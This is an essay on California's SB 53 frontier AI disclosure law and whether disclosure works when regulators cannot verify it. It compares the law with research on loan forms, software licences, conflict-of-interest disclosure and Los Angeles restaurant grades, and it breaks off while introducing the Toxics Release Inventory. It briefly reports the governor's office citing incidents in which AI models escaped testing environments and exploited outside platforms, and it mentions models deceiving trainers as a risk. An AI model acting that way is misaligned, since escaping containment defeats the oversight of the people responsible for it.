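# Does mandatory AI safety disclosure work when regulators cannot evaluate what is disclosed?

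## What the AI disclosure laws require, and how they are meant to work

Disclosure laws require companies to publish or report facts about themselves, and mostly leave others to decide what to do with that information. American lawmakers have long used them for loans, restaurant kitchens, toxic emissions and company shares. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each extended the approach to artificial intelligence, with a law that requires safety plans and incident reports from the companies that train the most powerful AI models (John Bailey, *Regulating the Frontier*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

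California's SB 53 came first and inspired the other two laws. It sets no minimum level of safety for models. Developers describe their precautions in their own words, and the state agencies that receive some of this material have little capacity to judge it. Whether such a law can still change what developers do depends a good deal on what they must write down and who can use it.

### Whom SB 53 covers

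Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a much stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

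Nearly all of the law's requirements concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up across many small incidents, however large the total. It also excludes falls in share prices and risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

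### What developers must write

The central document is the safety framework, which a large frontier developer must write, post conspicuously on its website, carry out and comply with. It must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Three concern the models: the thresholds at which the developer would regard a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The other seven concern the organisation: the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) against theft, incident response, internal governance, the risks of internal use, the use of national and international standards, and when to revise the framework.

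The Legislature required developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk but did not specify what a good approach would be. According to the staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the bill prescribes no standards for the disclosures, and developers simply explain whether and how they assess and manage this risk. A developer that set its danger threshold absurdly high would apparently satisfy this part of the law, as long as it described the threshold.

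But once a developer has published a commitment, the state can enforce it. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, stress that the promises in a framework are legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each failure to keep them. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change its promises, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. It does not need any agency to approve the change or accept the justification.

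Frontier developers must also publish a second document, a transparency report, with each new or substantially modified model. Most need only give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the longer report on tests and safeguards that developers already tend to publish with a new model. The law does not require them to publish the test data, prompts or logs.

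Large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final text makes them confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law.

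Frontier developers of any size must also report a critical safety incident, one of four kinds of event that the law defines, to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Unlike the European Union's code of practice, the law does not require developers to explain the cause. These reports are confidential too.

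### Redactions, false statements and fines

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or obtain the documents through a lawsuit.

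No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are carrying out their own frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances, an exception legislators added late in the bill's passage.

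Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a missing or deficient document, a forbidden statement, an unreported incident or a broken framework commitment. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as "large", $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

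| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | The Attorney General can sue over a deficient framework or a broken commitment |
| Transparency report for a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public | The Attorney General can sue a large developer over a deficient report |
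| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Cal OES must restrict access; it has no stated duty to review |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Cal OES, in confidence | Cal OES must review developers' reports, and may pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, federal authorities and state agencies |

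New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but Kodama and Chen identify three important differences. Under the New York law, developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, their frameworks must be more detailed, and the requirements take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also combines safety frameworks with incident reports. Most of what follows concerns California, where developers have had to comply since the start of 2026.

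### Who is there to read it

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs developers and the public to a secure portal at the agency's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights, but a less obvious one for a quarterly summary of whether a model might deceive the people who train it.

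The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions for SB 53, out of 1,914 at Cal OES, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). They would cost $618,000 a year and were meant to set up the channels for receiving reports. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both items as proposed. According to the Senate agenda, the administration admitted that earlier estimates of the bill's cost had left out Cal OES because of late amendments.

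The state proposed four times as many people for the office that can sue as for Cal OES, which receives the confidential risk summaries. Head counts are an imperfect measure of an office's ability, and at least one researcher who has written at length about implementing SB 53, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

### What "cannot evaluate" means

The complaint that regulators cannot evaluate AI disclosures bundles together several problems with quite different remedies.

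One reason regulators may be unable to evaluate a disclosure is that they lack expertise. Somebody has to read the description of a test, such as one of whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and notice if the testers used a weak version of the model or stopped too soon. Few people can do this, and AI companies want to hire most of them. But this is the most ordinary of the problems, because a state can hire or borrow experts, or contract for their time.

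Experts could not evaluate much with what the law now provides, because they would lack access to the evidence. A reviewer who reads in a summary that a model stayed below a threshold cannot tell how hard anyone tried to push the model over it. To find out, the reviewer needs the underlying results, and often the model itself. A small agency with good access could do more in this kind of review than a large agency without it.

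SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES or the Attorney General to inspect a developer's premises, test a model, demand a better assessment or delay a release. Lawmakers considered requiring outside audits as a substitute but dropped the idea. According to an earlier analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have undergone annual audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires developers to describe how they approach the use of third parties and to disclose how far third parties took part in the assessments for a new model, but it does not require developers to use them.

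The last problem is the lack of an agreed scientific test, which is the hardest to fix with money or statutes. An inspector can measure the temperature of a restaurant's refrigerator and compare it with a number in a rulebook. There is no comparable measure of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and no agreed limit on how high that chance can be. The Assembly committee's staff noted that developers' model cards vary so much in depth that readers may wrongly conclude that one company's model is safer than another's. Politicians who want mandatory audits face the same difficulty, because auditors would also lack an agreed test. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described lawmakers who were still learning what AI evaluators do and where the job goes wrong.

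An ordinary agency can do many of the checks without technical expertise. A clerk can see whether a framework exists, whether it covers all ten topics and whether an amended version came with a justification. A lawyer with no technical training can compare the framework with a system card and notice that the developer promised a test but did not report one. Verifying that a test produced the reported result requires evidence. Judging whether passing it makes the model safe enough is a scientific question, which for some risks nobody inside or outside government can yet answer.

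### What it would mean for disclosure to work

A disclosure law works when the disclosure is true and specific, someone understands it, someone acts on it, and the developer then changes its conduct. Companies can publish a great deal without any of this happening, so the number or length of the documents is a poor measure of success.

Each of these can fail on its own. A framework may be honest but so general that it commits the company to nothing. A detailed system card may go unread, or its readers may miss the passage that matters. A researcher may spot the problem but have no way to make the company act. Even a lawsuit may end with the company paying a fine and rewriting the offending sentence without changing its testing programme. Conduct here means actions such as running an additional test, tightening security around model weights, postponing a release or giving an outside evaluator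 longer with a model.

Two things complicate the evidence. First, the steps in the sequence may happen out of order. A company that expects scrutiny may fix problems before it publishes, so outsiders would see only a clean report. Second, the leading developers had begun publishing safety frameworks before any state required it. The Legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, adding that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. A good framework in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law produced it. A change that followed a particular reader's objection to a particular disclosure is much stronger evidence of the law's effect.

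### Five routes without an expert regulator

Supporters of disclosure usually expect it to work through mechanisms other than an official at Cal OES finding a flaw in a risk summary. Each mechanism relies on different people and fails for different reasons.

The simplest mechanism is that having to write the document makes the company more disciplined, even if no one outside reads it. A developer that must describe how it reviews risk before a release has to have some review to describe, and someone has to be responsible for it. Executives who would never have asked about the security of model weights may ask once the company can be penalized for false statements in its published account. The weakness is that drafting can become a specialist task, and a legal department can then produce a compliant framework without involving the engineers or changing how they work.

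Intermediaries such as journalists, academics, watchdog groups and investors' analysts can do some of the reading. They may understand a system card better than any state employee, and they can compare one company with another or this year's promises with last year's. They can also test a released model without relying on the developer's word. But they have nothing to read on the subjects that SB 53 keeps confidential. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, which will make it hard for outsiders to connect an incident with a particular company's framework.

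Under false-statement liability, the Attorney General does not have to prove that a developer's safety threshold was unwise, only that the developer failed to do what it said it would do or claimed to have done something it had not. Courts routinely decide disputes of this kind, and during a lawsuit the state can obtain evidence that no summary contains. But the same liability gives developers a reason to avoid specific promises. If a developer promises a month of outside testing before every release, anyone can tell when it has broken that promise, whereas a promise to *consider* outside testing, where appropriate, is almost impossible to break. SB 53 leaves the wording to the developer, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise the vaguer promise.

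Unlike outsiders, employees know what the company actually did. They can compare its conduct with its published framework and identify a specific breach of a legal duty, rather than having only a vague sense that the company is cutting corners. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report that they reasonably believe the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through catastrophic risk. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing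 contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

These protections are strong but cover only a small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. Contractors were dropped from the bill, according to the Assembly committee. The article's title slightly overstates the loss, because other employees still have some protection. As Kodama and Chen point out, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of a statute to the government or to a responsible manager, and a company that breaks its own safety framework now commits such a violation. But an engineer outside the safety team who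 believes that a model is dangerous has much less protection if the company is following its framework and breaking no other rule. Neither the catastrophic-risk provisions nor the general law, as Kodama and Chen describe it, lists journalists among the people to whom an employee may safely speak.

Finally, disclosure may supply evidence for later laws, even if nobody fixes anything today. As incident reports accumulate, legislators could find patterns in them and write better rules than they could by guessing. Besides the annual incident report, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report each year on what whistleblowers have said, and the Department of Technology to advise whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. This is the most modest and the slowest of the five routes. Supporters sometimes overlook that it works only if the law collects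 the evidence later lawmakers turn out to need, which legislators had to guess at in 2025.

### The case for transparency first, and the case against

SB 53 builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the report from a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's motto was "trust but verify". The group argued partly from the history of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. It reasoned that AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the abilities and dangers of their models, and that public policy will be better if officials and outside experts can see what the developers see.

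The tobacco case is a good argument for disclosure but a somewhat awkward one for SB 53, because the damning material in that case was internal research. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its own summary of its research on released models and sends its summaries about internal use to Cal OES in confidence.

A second defence is that disclosure offers a way to learn while it is uncertain what rules AI needs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to carry out SB 53, describes this uncertainty as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Those who distrust regulation more generally reach a similar conclusion. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules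 can, and the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises a choice that leaves developers room to experiment.

One objection is that California relies on developers' disclosures without providing a way to verify them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the present duties consist mainly of disclosures that developers write themselves, and that companies' own risk reports understate threats and omit important facts. Moses argues that the state should make developers accept more independent evaluators. The text of SB 53 largely supports the objection. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the statute contains no power to inspect or test, and the Attorney General can sue only after someone has found a reason to. Singer, Ziosi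 and colleagues do concede that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and that it must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Disclosure may also give the public false comfort. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law aimed only at the largest models might create a false sense of security. Critics of disclosure can make the same objection to a state collecting safety documents it cannot check, because people who see that a company has complied with California's AI safety law may well assume that someone in California has looked into the safety of its AI.

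Lawmakers have since slowly begun to add some of the missing parts. Moses summarises two newer laws, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a class of state-credentialed verification organisations, which developers may hire but don't have to. The criteria for credentials are due in May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for AI auditors from 2029.

In November 2026 the governor's office went much further. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, that independent testing be mandatory at every stage from training to deployment, that developers report more kinds of incident, and that officials be able to order an emergency shutdown. The Legislature would have to turn most of these proposals into law, but they amount to a judgement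 that transparency, which the same administration chose first, is not enough.

Critics can fairly treat this as a concession. Defenders can say it follows their plan, which was to require disclosure in 2025 and adopt firmer rules once the evidence came in. The defenders' reading holds only if that evidence came through disclosure. The governor's office instead cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, along with the industry's push to have AI systems build their own successors. Such events can lead a legislature to act whether or not companies have filed disclosures.

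## Consumer contracts and loan forms

The argument over SB 53 continues an older one about whether disclosure laws work at all. The most sweeping case against them comes from two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), a draft of an article they published the next year, they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require pawnshops, dog breeders and many others to disclose information. They then reviewed research on whether such laws help the people who receive the information and concluded that they generally don't. They later expanded the argument into a book, and in a post about the book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

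"The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" objects specifically to laws that require an experienced party, such as a lender or a doctor, to give standard information to an inexperienced person in the hope that the person will choose better. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which consumers don't use to make this kind of choice, so only some of the argument applies to it.

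### What everyone has to get right

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers, companies and readers each do several difficult things.

Lawmakers must find a problem that needs regulating, decide that information would solve it, choose the information and describe it clearly. They often start from what the professors call a "trouble story", such as a family that lost its home, without knowing how common the trouble is. They then ask for too much, because someone can always imagine a reader who would benefit from one more fact, and because each new scandal adds a requirement and old ones are rarely removed. To write a precise list, lawmakers must know in advance what will matter, but a vague standard leaves companies unsure what to disclose. For example, a doctor who must mention any side effect that a reasonable patient would find significant has more than twenty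 to consider for aspirin alone.

For disclosure to work, companies have to work out what the law requires, collect the data and present it clearly. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to disclose interest rates and fees, and the Federal Reserve's rules under it became so complicated that even its own pamphlets on how to comply violated them. Companies also have to be willing to disclose unfavourable information. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might have a bad influence on the doctors' behaviour. More often they presented them as a reward for better care.

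Ben-Shahar and Schneider's example of campus crime reports is a warning for anyone designing a system for reporting AI incidents. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 colleges and universities to publish crime statistics, and one expert who audits them had never found a campus in full compliance. Worse, a college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes will record more of them, which makes it look more dangerous. An AI developer that searches hard for incidents will likewise have more to report than one that barely looks.

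Finally, readers must find the document, read it, understand it and work out what it means for them. They must also want to make the decision, which many people don't. In one study, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information but only 33 on wanting to make their own medical decisions. Lawmakers consider each form separately, even though every disclosure competes with all the others for the public's attention.

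Having experts approve the wording does not help much. Before people join a medical trial in the United States, a review committee must approve what the researchers will tell them. Yet in one careful study of cancer trials, many participants did not realise that nobody had proved the treatment was the best for their cancer. Committees reviewing the same trial also disagree enormously about what to tell participants. An expert agency that only vetted the text of AI safety frameworks might do no better.

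### Why legislators keep choosing disclosure

The Truth in Lending Act passed the Senate 92 to 0. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure is popular because it costs the government almost nothing and offends few people. It leaves prices and products alone, which suits believers in free markets, and it is meant to give people more control over their lives. Companies seldom fight it hard, since they prefer it to stricter rules. When a disclosure law fails, its supporters tend to conclude that the form needs more work. Even after the subprime mortgage crisis, which followed decades of mandatory loan disclosure, reformers still saw disclosure as central to the solution.

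Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main political worry is that legislators who pass a disclosure law will think they have dealt with the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urged policymakers to work out which problems need regulation and then find out what would help.

SB 53 fits much of this account because it costs little and followed the veto of a stricter bill. But the governor's call for firmer rules in November 2026 suggests that the law has not made California's government complacent.

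### Who reads the fine print

Defenders of disclosure reply that a few careful readers may be enough to get decent terms for buyers who don't read them. According to the informed-minority argument, a seller in a competitive market cannot easily tell careful buyers from careless ones, so it has to offer everyone terms good enough to keep the careful ones.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the software licence, and most of those read no more than a small portion. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, citing an earlier draft of the study, add that the typical visit to the licence page lasted 29 seconds. That is enough time to read fewer than 150 words, and the licences averaged more than 2,000.

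Far too few shoppers read the licence for the informed-minority argument to hold, at least in this market. If 100,000 people shop for a program, between 100 and 200 of them will open the licence. Even if a harsh term drives all of those readers away, the seller loses at most 0.2% of its potential customers, and the term is still worth keeping if it earns more than the lost sales.

Displaying a software licence more prominently also does little to get shoppers to look at it. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed 47,399 households across 81 software retailers and found that shoppers were only about 0.36 percent more likely to view a licence when it was more prominent. In the same browsing data, people who read a licence were equally likely to buy however one-sided its terms were.

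Companies can also give careful readers a better deal without extending it to everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the cable company Comcast, which let customers keep their right to sue if they notified the company within 30 days of receiving its terms. Only people who had read the terms would know to do so.

Software licences are admittedly a hard test of disclosure, because they are dull and most buyers will never have a dispute that depends on them. The study also counted ordinary shoppers, but a single journalist who reads a licence can warn thousands of people.

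### What a better form can do

The best evidence that disclosure can improve comes from mortgages. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) interviewed 36 recent borrowers at length and then tested disclosure forms on more than 800 mortgage customers. They compared the forms then in use with their own prototype, which put a loan's main costs and traps in one document.

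*How to Improve Mortgage Disclosures* (Salmon, 2007), a blog post on the study, reports that 80% of people with the new form answered at least 70% of the questions about the loan correctly, against 29% of people with the existing forms. Two-thirds of borrowers did not know that they would pay a substantial penalty for refinancing within two years. *FTC Releases Mortgage Study* (ALTA, 2007), a summary from the title insurers' trade association, adds that the new form helped both prime and subprime borrowers, and helped most with complicated loans.

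This is a strong reply to the claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed", because the forms caused much of the public's apparent inability to understand mortgages. But Lacko and Pappalardo measured whether people understood a loan, not whether they then got a cheaper one. They also designed the prototype for fixed-rate loans, though they thought it could be extended to adjustable-rate ones.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the FTC study and accept that very simple information sometimes works, as with the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, but they doubt that lawmakers will keep such forms simple. Other scholars think they claim too much. A reviewer of their book in The Regulatory Review accuses them of ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. In another review, *TMI?*, Bubb points out that they judge disclosure against an ideal of "full disclosure", which tries to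 equip people for complex decisions. A law could fall well short of that ideal and still make companies behave better.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The worst criticism of disclosure so far is that it wastes time, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can also do harm. The paper studied conflicts of interest, in which an adviser gains if the client makes a particular choice. The usual remedy is to require the adviser to disclose the conflict.

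The experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as estimators guessed the value of each jar and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw it for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Students acting as advisers could examine the jar closely, and then suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this incentive.

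The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports what the advisers suggested, and how far they departed from their own private estimates:

| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Gap from the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 too high |
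| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 too high |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough to compensate. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the advisers therefore earned more with disclosure than without it, and the estimators earned less.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect to be doubted may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that a client who was warned has only himself to blame, which the researchers call moral licensing. In later work, people judged it less unethical to mislead someone if a disclosure came first. In an experiment that used house prices instead of coins, estimators were also worse off when they knew about the conflict.

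Results from students guessing at coins may not apply to a company with lawyers and a reputation. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure may work better when people can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback, but they doubt that either is practical where bias is hard to identify. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are also sceptical of the more encouraging experiments, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

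### What carries over to safety frameworks

Most of the problems with readers of consumer contracts and loan forms do not apply to SB 53, which does not depend on members of the public studying a framework before they use a chatbot. The likely readers are researchers, journalists and lawyers who have chosen to read it and know something about the subject, and so few companies have to publish one that a determined person could read them all. The software data also matter little here, because a seller can ignore two lost customers in a thousand, but one reader who spots a broken promise can take it to the Attorney General or a newspaper. Evidence about professional readers, such as the analysts who study company filings, is more relevant.

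Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that watchdog groups need compulsory disclosures, since these groups can get information in other ways and often test products themselves. This is a good point about household products such as toasters, but it is only partly right about AI. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but they cannot check how well the developer guards the weights or what it does with models in-house.

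An AI developer describes its precautions in its own words, as the health plans did when they explained how they paid their doctors, and it has the same reasons to make those precautions sound good. California has not prescribed a common form that researchers could test and improve. Even if it did, the mortgage study would be an imperfect guide to testing it. Lacko and Pappalardo could mark borrowers' answers right or wrong because they knew what each loan cost, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers about the dangers of an AI model.

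Whether moral licensing carries over to AI developers is less clear. A developer that has published a frank account of a model's risks might feel freer to release it, but the coin-jar experiment cannot establish that companies behave this way. Unlike the advisers in the experiment, who faced no punishment, developers can be fined under SB 53. The fines may deter a developer from lying about a risk, but because of the law's good-faith exception, they will do little about one whose staff sincerely and reasonably think their model is safer than it is.

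Disclosure can also weaken other legal protections. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term because the company hid it from the customer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that a company can defeat this argument by showing that it handed over the required form, whether or not anyone could understand it. A developer sued over a disaster might similarly argue that it had published the risk and followed its framework. That defence would be weaker if the developer had broken specific promises in the framework.

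## Restaurant grades and toxic release figures

Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider made an exception for the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. Supporters of disclosure often cite those grades, along with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that factories release. Both programmes give the public short, comparable facts instead of pages of text. Both also seemed to work, with less food poisoning in Los Angeles and far less reported pollution nationwide. Researchers have since rechecked both results and found them less solid than commonly believed.

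### Letter grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 had to display the score itself instead of a letter.

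Government inspectors produced these grades. They had been visiting the county's restaurants for years, mostly at random times, and they deducted set points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. They could also close a restaurant with a severe problem. The cards showed customers a judgement an expert had already made. The Los Angeles grades are therefore weak evidence that laws like SB 53 work, because under those laws developers report on themselves and no inspector has visited.

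*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined the county's inspection results with restaurants' sales-tax records and hospital admissions from across California. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell about 1% at those with a C.

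Hygiene scores rose too, from an average of about 75 to about 90 within three years, but most of the increase came from two changes to the scoring rules. Jin and Leslie attributed only 4.4 points to mandatory grade cards. In cities where displaying the card was still voluntary, the gain was 3.25 points, though owners there may have been preparing for it to become mandatory.

Some of the improvement was probably due to lenient inspectors. After the grade cards were introduced, a striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were most likely overlooking small violations that would have dropped a restaurant below an A. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws, notes that the Stanford legal scholar Daniel Ho later found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

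Jin and Leslie needed a measure that lenient inspectors could not affect, so they used hospital records. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. In their full analysis, they also compared these admissions with those for digestive disorders not caused by food, in case something else had changed in the county's hospitals. They estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced foodborne admissions by about 20%.

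*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the earlier study appeared. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates the 2019 paper identified.

### The outbreak before the grades

Ho and his co-authors were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and King County, not trying to refute the finding, when they discovered that foodborne hospital admissions vary so erratically that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. To understand why Los Angeles had shown such a clear fall, they extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and collected reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous. In the late 1990s Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions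 a year for salmonella, but 1,701 confirmed cases.

The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter handling. Salmonella cases were therefore already falling when the grade cards appeared. In 1998 the rate of reported cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

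Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so its figures had no similar peak and decline. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, and so mistook a regional recovery for the effect of a local policy. Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties as though those counties had introduced grading in 1998, and found much the same apparent benefit.

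The original statistical model also had a flaw. It allowed foodborne and other digestive admissions to follow separate trends in Los Angeles, but assumed that they shared one trend everywhere else. Across the rest of Southern California, foodborne admissions fell by a little under a fifth while other digestive admissions rose by about 9%, almost exactly as in Los Angeles. The model combined these opposite trends into a single fall of about 5%. Compared with that figure, the fall in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles looked unusually steep and the rise in other digestive admissions looked unusually large. Together, these two errors produced an apparent benefit of about a quarter when there was none.

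The table uses data from 1995 to 1999 to show how the estimate for compulsory grading changes as these problems are fixed. Jin and Leslie's main analysis left out Campylobacter, a leading cause of food poisoning. The percentages are approximate, and the first is larger than the original 20% because Ho and colleagues' data differed slightly.

| Comparison | Model | Estimated fall in foodborne admissions | Statistically significant? |
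|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles with the rest of California | Original | 27% | Yes |
| Rest of Southern California, as if it had adopted grades, with the rest of the state | Original | 24% | Yes |
| Los Angeles with the rest of California | Corrected | 18% | Yes |
| The same, with campylobacter added | Corrected | 10% | No |
| Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California | Corrected | None | No |

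In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that Los Angeles had a marked decline relative to central and northern California, but agreed that it did not differ significantly from the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties as well.

Hygiene grading could in principle have immediately reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles, but the timing is strong evidence against it. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) point out in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that illness had been falling since 1994. The supposed effect also appeared at full strength across the whole region in the first three months of 1998. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year, so many had no grade card by then.

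Ho and colleagues did not recheck the findings on scores and revenue, which still suggest that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants had good reason to want an A. There is no longer good evidence that fewer people became ill, although a small benefit could easily go undetected in such erratic data.

### What factories had to report

The Toxics Release Inventory resembles SB 53 more closely than the restaurant grades do, because factories supply their own figures. Congress created it in 1986 as a late addition to a law on chemical emergencies. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing information seemed weak compared with legal limits on pollution.

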